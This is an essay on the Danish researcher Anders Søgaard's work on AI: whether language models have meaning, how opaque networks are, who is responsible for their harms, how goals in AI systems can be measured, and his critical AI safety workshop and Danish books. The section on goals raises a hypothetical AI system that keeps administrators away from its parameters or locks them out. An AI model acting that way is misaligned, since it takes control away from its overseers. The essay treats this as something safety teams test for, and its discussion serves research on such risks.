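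Othello allows a cleaner test because researchers know everything about its world, which consists of 64 squares and a few rules. Søgaard's slides for a 2024 talk, *Hvorfra ved vi, hvad en sprogmodel ved?* ("How do we know what a language model knows?"), describe training models on written records of games and then using Procrustes alignment, the rotation method from his translation work, to see whether they had reconstructed the board. Yifei Yuan and Søgaard reported in 2025 that seven language models had reconstructed the board, with up to 99% accuracy in matching without labelled pairs. In a second 2025 study, Søgaard and five colleagues trained a model on both moves and pictures of the board. It played better and was more robust than models trained only on moves.

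So a model can work out a spatial layout from a list of moves alone. But a complete list of moves determines the position of every piece, whereas ordinary writing leaves out most of what its readers can see. The benefit from pictures doesn't contradict Søgaard's view, since he claims that text can be enough, not that it is the best way to learn.

### Landgrebe and Smith's answer

In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) respond to Søgaard's 2022 article by rejecting the distinction it relies on. They argue that people connect words as they do because they use them to talk about things. Once a sentence is written down, only a trace of those intentions remains in the order of the symbols, and this trace is what a model captures. For machines, they write, "inferential semantics is just syntax", and calling it semantics doesn't turn it into meaning. They compare this to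 defining flying as moving in the air, then jumping up and down and shouting "See, I am flying!"

Some of their other points are weaker. They object that Søgaard's radio would need a will, because he writes that it "wants" to learn colour words, but an ordinary training procedure would be enough. They say that translation and classification require no semantics, which makes it hard to think of any behaviour that could count as evidence against them. They also deny that machines will ever understand anything. This lets them avoid Søgaard's argument about hand-written grammars, but it also removes any advantage that their own approach was supposed to have.

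Their central point still holds, and one can take it further than they do. In each experiment, a researcher builds the map between words and colours or pictures. The text on a hard drive contains the same statistics, and a researcher could extract the same pattern from it, but nobody thinks the hard drive refers to anything. If being alignable is enough for reference, it is unclear why the model should refer when the hard drive does not.

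*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) does not cite their reply, but it contains part of an answer. Søgaard borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shea's condition that a structural match gives a system content only if the match helps explain how the system succeeds at its task. A language model uses the distances between words to draw inferences and complete analogies, whereas a hard drive does nothing with them. Søgaard also cites studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure matched that of other languages or of knowledge databases.

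That answers the hard drive example, but it doesn't fully answer Landgrebe and Smith. Because a model's task is to predict text, they can say that the model succeeds by matching how people write about colours, and that the colours themselves explain only why people write that way.

### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard presented the 2025 paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference in his field. In it, he sorts the debate into five positions and adds his own.

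| Position | Do models have inferential semantics? | Do they have referential semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Structural match | Yes | Yes, because their internal structure resembles the world's |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because of their causal links to people who use the words |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only if they have learned from human feedback |
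| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through both structure and causal links |

Søgaard places Searle, Bender and Koller, and Landgrebe and Smith in the "syntax only" group, though he suspects they would accept "inference only" if pressed. Language models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to generalise. He thinks generalising well requires some grasp of how meanings relate.

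Søgaard argues that if models learned only relations between words, as "inference only" holds, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from them without translations. Researchers have done that, so he concludes that the models must have learned more. The first step is doubtful, because a dictionary links words to other words, and two languages could share a pattern of inferences without either model being connected to anything outside text. The dictionaries alone are therefore weak evidence against the version of "inference only" that Baggio and Murphy defend in *On the referential capacity of language models*. The picture and colour experiments are better evidence against it.

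Søgaard distinguishes weak reference, which connects words to some representation of the world, such as a vision model's, from strong reference, which connects them to the world itself. He claims evidence only for weak reference. In 2023 he had written, without that qualification, that what a word refers to is probably learnable from raw text.

He also has to explain why simple devices don't understand. Watt's centrifugal governor, which regulates a steam engine, has a moving part that tracks the engine's speed. In both the 2024 slides and the 2025 paper, he answers that the governor lacks a world model. The paper defines this as a network of concepts with recognisable relations that covers a sizeable part of everyday life. By that standard the Othello models don't have a world model either, but they show how one might arise.

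The idea of communicative chains comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A name refers to a person because someone gave it to them and others passed it on, whatever later speakers believe. On this view, a language model can refer because it learned its words from people who were already using them. Søgaard finds this too permissive, since a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would have the same links to the people it learned from. He adds that every model starts from random numbers that affect how it turns out, and that no outside cause fully determines these numbers. He admits that a persistent opponent could count the random number generator as an outside cause.

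Søgaard uses a thought experiment to object to the "chatbots only" view. Suppose a language model is already so good at dialogue that training it on human feedback changes none of its parameters. The resulting chatbot is identical to the original model, yet on this view only the chatbot refers to anything. If people copied both models, and then copied the copies, some of these identical files would understand and others would not, which Søgaard calls absurd.

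Kripke's followers need not agree, because they already hold that perfect duplicates can differ if their histories do. Søgaard is committed to something similar, because he holds that models refer to colours mainly through structure but to people mainly through communicative chains. Two identical models with different histories could therefore use the name "James" for different men.

Accepting those chains is the clearest change in his view. In two articles, from 2022 and 2023, he defended reference through structure alone, and the 2025 paper lists both under that position. He does not claim to have proved the combined view and calls it "more agnostic" than the others. He also wrote a chapter with Thor Grünbaum, "Large Language Models and Linguistic Understanding", for a 2025 collection on AI and law, where part of the question is whether such models can help draft legal decisions.

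*Epistemic Drift in Mind-Model Systems* (2026), which PhilPeople lists among his publications, complicates the structural argument in another way. The usual account is that language models resemble the world because they model human minds, which in turn model the world. According to the abstract, minds also model language models. If people have begun to think and write more like chatbots, a match between human minds and language models is weaker evidence that both have independently got the world right.

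## The philosophy centre, the Danish books and his public views

Søgaard's Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence (CPAI) works on what AI and philosophy can learn from each other. It describes itself as a research collective of philosophers, computer scientists, linguists, physicists, neuroscientists and artists. It says it brings them together because philosophers need a common vocabulary with AI researchers to contribute to the field.

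Besides the people who run the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence with Søgaard, the names that recur in its *Publications* are Ninell Oldenburg, Filippos Stamatiou, Ruchira Dhar and Sandrine Schiller. Their subjects include how to explain AI decisions, what it means for a language model to know something, and chatbots that companies optimise for engagement. In October 2026 the centre had two events on its calendar, a workshop on AI safety and a five-day conference on models of consciousness.

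In his own papers from these years, Søgaard repeatedly answers criticisms of AI systems by arguing that people have the same flaws.

### Opacity and blame

In a 2024 article in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy, Søgaard asks what makes neural networks opaque, or hard to understand. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot explain in general why it gives a certain output for a certain input. He calls it training-opaque if they cannot explain how the training data produced its parameters, the numbers it calculates with.

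Other researchers had blamed the opacity of neural networks on five properties. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that is easy to understand, such as a small decision tree (a short series of if–then questions), and asking whether the model becomes opaque.

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
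| Continuity: calculating with continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: effects that are not simply proportional | No | No |
| Instrumentality: parameters without a defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: learning from one small random batch after another | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference |

A tax that starts above a certain income is nonlinear, but taxpayers can follow it. Nobody can follow a decision tree with a million nested questions. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, because their final values may depend on the order of thousands of examples, and engineers usually don't record that order.

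Søgaard argues that to understand a network, researchers need a much smaller model that behaves almost the same way. Making the network linear or replacing its continuous values with yes-or-no ones will not make it understandable, in his view. He compares using a smaller model to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a shorter summary is easier to read but leaves more out. Some methods can remove 19 out of 20 parameters with little loss of accuracy, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left.

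The philosopher John Zerilli had argued in 2022 that a linear model remains intelligible however large it is, because a person can inspect it piece by piece. Søgaard replies that some tiny nonlinear models are easy to understand, so linearity cannot be what matters. He is right, but Zerilli's point about inspecting the pieces still holds. If a spam filter simply adds up a score for each word, a user can look up how much "lottery" counted, even if the filter scores a million words. In a neural network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so looking up single parameters explains very little. Søgaard grants that such dependencies make networks more complex, but he gives them too little weight in his account.

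He ends by comparing networks with people. Mary, an imaginary doctor, has by coincidence seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses it in another patient with bushy eyebrows, she may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her. Nobody can record everything that happened in her brain or recover every experience that shaped her judgement, whereas engineers can record every calculation in a network and, if they choose, every step of its training. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people. But the health authorities can question Mary or take away her licence without a record of what happened in her brain, and it is less obvious whom they should hold responsible for a network's mistake.

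Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele’s Digital Zygote*, discuss such a case. A spam filter catches an email saying that a child has tested positive for HIV. The parent never sees it, treatment doesn't start and the child dies. Some philosophers fear that neural networks create a "responsibility gap", meaning harms for which nobody is to blame because nobody could have foreseen them. Søgaard and Stamatiou argue that there is no such gap:

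1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen it.
2. A network starts from random numbers, learns from random batches, settles into one of a vast number of possible end states and then meets data that keep changing. Nobody can therefore divide its predictions into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones.
3. Developers must therefore be responsible for all of its predictions or for none.
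4. The same is true of people, whose genes are partly random and whose experiences come in an unpredictable order.
5. Networks therefore create no new gap, and the problem lies in the ordinary idea of responsibility.

The title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Diana, who knows the laws of nature and the state of the whole universe, creates a zygote so that the person it becomes, Ernie, will bring about a certain event thirty years later. Many people feel that Diana is to blame for the event. Søgaard and Stamatiou make Diana an ordinary programmer and the zygote a network with 80 billion parameters. She may still want the event to happen, but she can't calculate what the network will do, so the usual argument for blaming her no longer works.

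The second step is the weak one, because Søgaard and Stamatiou call an event foreseeable if most people would give it a high probability. By that standard a drunk driver could not foresee a crash, since most drunk drivers get home safely. They also cite a legal principle that asks only whether the *type* of harm was foreseeable, and the harm in their own example was foreseeable in that sense. A developer cannot know which email the filter will wrongly block, but can measure how often it makes this mistake and can expect some of those emails to be important. So developers can be responsible for some harms and not others.

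They also discuss a more moderate view from the philosopher Daniel Tigard. He had already argued that there is no responsibility gap, because people often cannot give adequate reasons for what they do either, and others still hold them to account. Søgaard and Stamatiou accept the comparison but conclude that human responsibility is doubtful too. Tigard's conclusion is more plausible, because courts distinguish negligence from bad luck every day, even if they sometimes get it wrong.

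To get around the dilemma, Søgaard and Stamatiou propose "p-responsibility", where the p stands for pragmatic. Someone is p-responsible for an event if restraining them is the most effective way to prevent it, whether or not they deserve blame. The most effective way to prevent harm from a spam filter is usually to take it off the market. Restraining the developer makes sense only if there is reason to expect more harmful products, for instance because the developer caused harm on purpose or has a bad record. They add that regulators could require large networks to pass tests of their short-term and long-term risks before release, and could test developers as well.

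They then say that nobody can tell in advance which developer will produce a harmful network, so regulation of this kind gives no reason to hold one developer more accountable than another. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that developers can test and improve risk estimates for machines, since a developer who skips the tests takes a bigger risk than one who runs them.

### Goals, intelligence and AI safety

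AI safety researchers want to know whether a system has acquired goals that nobody gave it, such as keeping administrators away from its parameters. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure this objectively.

One way to measure goal-directedness is by behaviour. Matt MacDermott and colleagues had proposed that a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse in a maze scores high if it keeps moving towards the cheese and low if it wanders at random.

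Rajcic and Søgaard first challenge this definition with unusual cases. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, wandering at random works as well as any other strategy, so the mouse seems to be pursuing black holes. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system cannot be directed towards something it cannot affect, which may resolve this case. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this depends on how one models the mouse's choices, but admit that such technical problems would be easy to fix.

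Their better objection is that different descriptions of the goal can predict the same behaviour, and the researcher has to choose which to test. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. If two mice compete, each one's best move also depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

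Another approach is to look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained a second program to identify a network's task from its raw parameters, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of parameters can serve the same goal.

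The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. They examined a network's parameters, whereas the method they criticise, by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, examines its activations, the values it computes while running. Reordering the units in a network's hidden layer doesn't change what the network computes, so two networks that do the same thing may have parameters that look unrelated. Søgaard makes this point in his article on opacity, where he calculates that even ten parameters in a layer can have more than 3.5 million equivalent orders. In his work on translation, he rotated one vector space onto another before comparing them. The probe may therefore have failed only because it used raw parameters.

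Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching AI agents in realistic simulations, without assuming that they have goals. They acknowledge that people's use of AI agents keeps changing, so a simulation may soon be out of date. Another problem is that observing features such as persistence, as they propose, requires deciding what the agent is persisting in, which brings back the question of how to describe its goal.

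They also discuss the reply most researchers would give, that goals may be elusive in theory but are still useful in practice, and they are largely willing to accept it. Their position is therefore less radical than the title sounds. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but engineers can measure it once they have chosen one. Similarly, a safety team that wants to know whether a model will lock out its administrators can define that outcome and test for it.

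In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI researchers often disagree about risk because they hold different, unstated views of what intelligence is. Realists think that a single process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover it, and that one can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, with no common scale. Many researchers hold views between these two.

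Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence is a clear example of realism. An agent's intelligence is Σ wV, summed over all environments, where V is how well the agent does in an environment and w is that environment's weight. Suppose program A scores 0.9 at chess and 0.2 at finding its way through a forest, while B scores 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, A gets 0.55 and B gets 0.50, but if the forest counts for 0.7 and chess for 0.3, A gets 0.41 and B gets 0.58. Pluralists deny that there is a correct set of weights.

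They also point to desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of distance and direction. The same method would do badly in a forest, where landmarks matter more. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, getting from one place to another, in different ways. According to the paper, pluralists would answer that the ants aren't solving that problem and merely follow chemical gradients. But the desert ants in the paper's own example calculate their route home, so the realists have the stronger argument here.

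The two views lead to different approaches to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend:

| | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | A superintelligent system that pursues its own goals | Harms in particular areas, such as biased algorithms in criminal justice, job losses and misinformation |
| Remedy | Methods meant to work for any system, such as training a model on general principles | Tests and safeguards for each use, such as health care or driving |
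| Regulation | Rules based on how capable a system is, and international standards | Rules based on what people use a system for |

Oldenburg and colleagues do not take sides. They hope that people will argue more productively once they know whether they disagree about evidence or about philosophy. Their overview is useful, but their main example of researchers reading the same evidence in opposite ways doesn't work. They contrast a 2023 paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 with a 2021 article by Melanie Mitchell that warned against such claims before GPT-4 existed. Much more capable models have appeared since Mitchell's article, so some of this disagreement may be about evidence.

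The link between realism and fear of superintelligence is also weaker than the table suggests. A system that is very good at hacking, persuasion and planning could be dangerous even if these are three unrelated abilities. Oldenburg and colleagues come close to saying this when they admit that the word "intelligence" no longer explains much if it covers every successful way of coping with an environment, and suggest that pluralists should ask instead how dangerous a system is to others. A pluralist who asks this could worry about catastrophe as much as any realist. Regulation is also hard to classify as realist or pluralist. They present the EU's AI Act as a pluralist law, relying on an article about the 2021 draft, but the final Act also has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

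The workshop in October 2026 was more openly critical of AI safety. Søgaard applied for and received DKK 66,000 (about EUR 9,000) to fund it. The summary in the Carlsberg Foundation's *Critical AI Safety Workshop* (2026) describes the field as "tightly entangled with Silicon Valley capital and dominated by white, male Westerners", and asks whose vision of the future it protects. The call for papers, PhilEvents' *CFP*, says that researchers disagree about what artificial general intelligence is, often publish without peer review, and rely on narrow philosophical assumptions about agency and deception. It also calls the differences between experts' estimates of catastrophe "so vast as to be meaningless".

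The programme for the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *1st Workshop on Critical AI Safety* lists keynotes by Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, Mollie Gleiberman, and the journalist Adam Becker. Nina Rajcic was to present the paper on goals, and Ilias Chalkidis of Copenhagen was to argue that people overlook deskilling and addiction as risks of AI. The programme lists no speaker as affiliated with an AI company or a safety organisation.

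The complaints about method deserve an answer, and the paper on goals supports some of them. The complaints about money and background are weaker. A field's funding may explain which risks it studies, but doesn't make those risks smaller. If experts' estimates differ enormously, that is a reason to be unsure rather than to prefer the low ones.

### Writing for Danish readers

Søgaard also publishes poetry. In a short text in Seismograf, he compares music to a motorway hotel whose best rooms are the ones where he can't tell the floor from the wall.

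He combined his literary and scientific sides in *Kunstig intelligens bagfra* ("Artificial intelligence from behind"), a 96-page book from 2022. Horak (2025), in *Boganmeldelser AI*, describes five chapters, which cover the history of AI, how machines learn, how people learn, what counts as a good explanation, and AI as a mirror. Søgaard calls the mirror the common thread of his work on AI. In his view, the technology gives people a reason to look critically at themselves and at ideas such as free will and consciousness. He does the same in his academic papers, where he turns questions about a network's opacity or a developer's guilt into questions about doctors and parents.

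The book ends with Søgaard's worries about AI. According to Horak, his greatest worry is that AI will increase inequality by favouring some groups over others. Søgaard thinks it could also reduce inequality, but only if people choose to use it that way. The same concern is still behind his work on neglected languages.

Horak, who works with digital learning at Søgaard's university, warmly recommends the book, praising its technical explanations and philosophical questions. On Aarhus Universitetsforlag's page for *Kunstig intelligens bagfra*, Ove Christensen of the review site Kulturkapellet calls it a personal book that mixes private memories with the history of AI, and notes that it has only a little about the effects on society. Publishers choose which reviews to quote, so Horak's review is the better guide to how readers received the book.

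His 2026 book for Danish readers, which makes 25 cases for slowness and reflection, had a cooler reception in at least one major newspaper. On 21 November, Politiken published a review by its architecture editor, Karsten R.S. Ifversen, titled *Bog om kunstig intelligens drukner i sine egne krumspring* (2026), roughly "Book on artificial intelligence drowns in its own contortions". The review's introduction calls the book a disappointment, though it says that the subject could not be more important and that the present day badly lacks both slowness and reflection. The headline suggests that the problem is how Søgaard writes rather than what he recommends.

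Nine days earlier, Weekendavisen had published its interview with him under a headline that means "Daring to shrug". Boye begins with a recent television debate in which the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, panicked about AI and the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg was smug about it. Søgaard, by contrast, stressed several times that the matter is not so black and white. The newspaper paraphrases him as saying that it is no use running away screaming, and that people should instead make a pact with AI, focusing on *lighed* and reflection rather than "the old song" about what is uniquely human.

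*Lighed* can mean either equality or likeness, and both would fit his views. He worried about equality in 2022, but likeness contrasts more sharply with the uniquely human and fits his habit of pointing out that people share the machine's faults. With either meaning, he is asking people to stop defending human uniqueness and to think about how they want to live with the technology.

It is unclear how likely Søgaard thinks an AI catastrophe is. The summary of his workshop grant mentions "alleged risks" to humanity but gives no estimate, and neither do his papers with Oldenburg, Rajcic and Stamatiou. He has been more specific about regulation, but only in the paper with Stamatiou, which suggests testing products before release and removing harmful ones, without endorsing any particular law.
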